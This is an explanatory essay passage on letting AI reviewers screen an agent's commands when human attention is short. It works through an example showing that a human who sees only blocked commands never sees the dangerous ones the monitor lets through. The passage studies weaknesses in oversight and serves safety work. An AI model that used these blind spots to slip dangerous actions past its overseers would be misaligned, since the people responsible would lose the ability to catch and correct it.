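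The case for AI review starts from the same shortage of human attention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can work too fast for people to oversee effectively, and that overseeing them can defeat the purpose of using them. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members for its 2026 conference, nearly three times as many as the year before, while the AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper and took less than a day. When a person has only a few seconds for each command, an AI reviewer that catches most of the dangerous ones is probably better than a person who just clicks to approve. People can then spend their time on plans, irreversible actions and changes to important systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

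Under this division of labour, the person sees only what the AI reviewer sends her, so she never sees the dangerous commands it allows. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, and the AI reviewer misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would block about 17 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. If she read all 57 blocked commands, she might conclude that the reviewer was overcautious, because the three or so dangerous commands it missed would be among the 9,943 it allowed. To find them, she would have to check a sample of the allowed commands or trace damage back to its cause.

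She would also need to stay good at recognising dangerous commands after the AI had taken over most of the reviewing that gave her practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which uses some of the time the AI reviewer saves.
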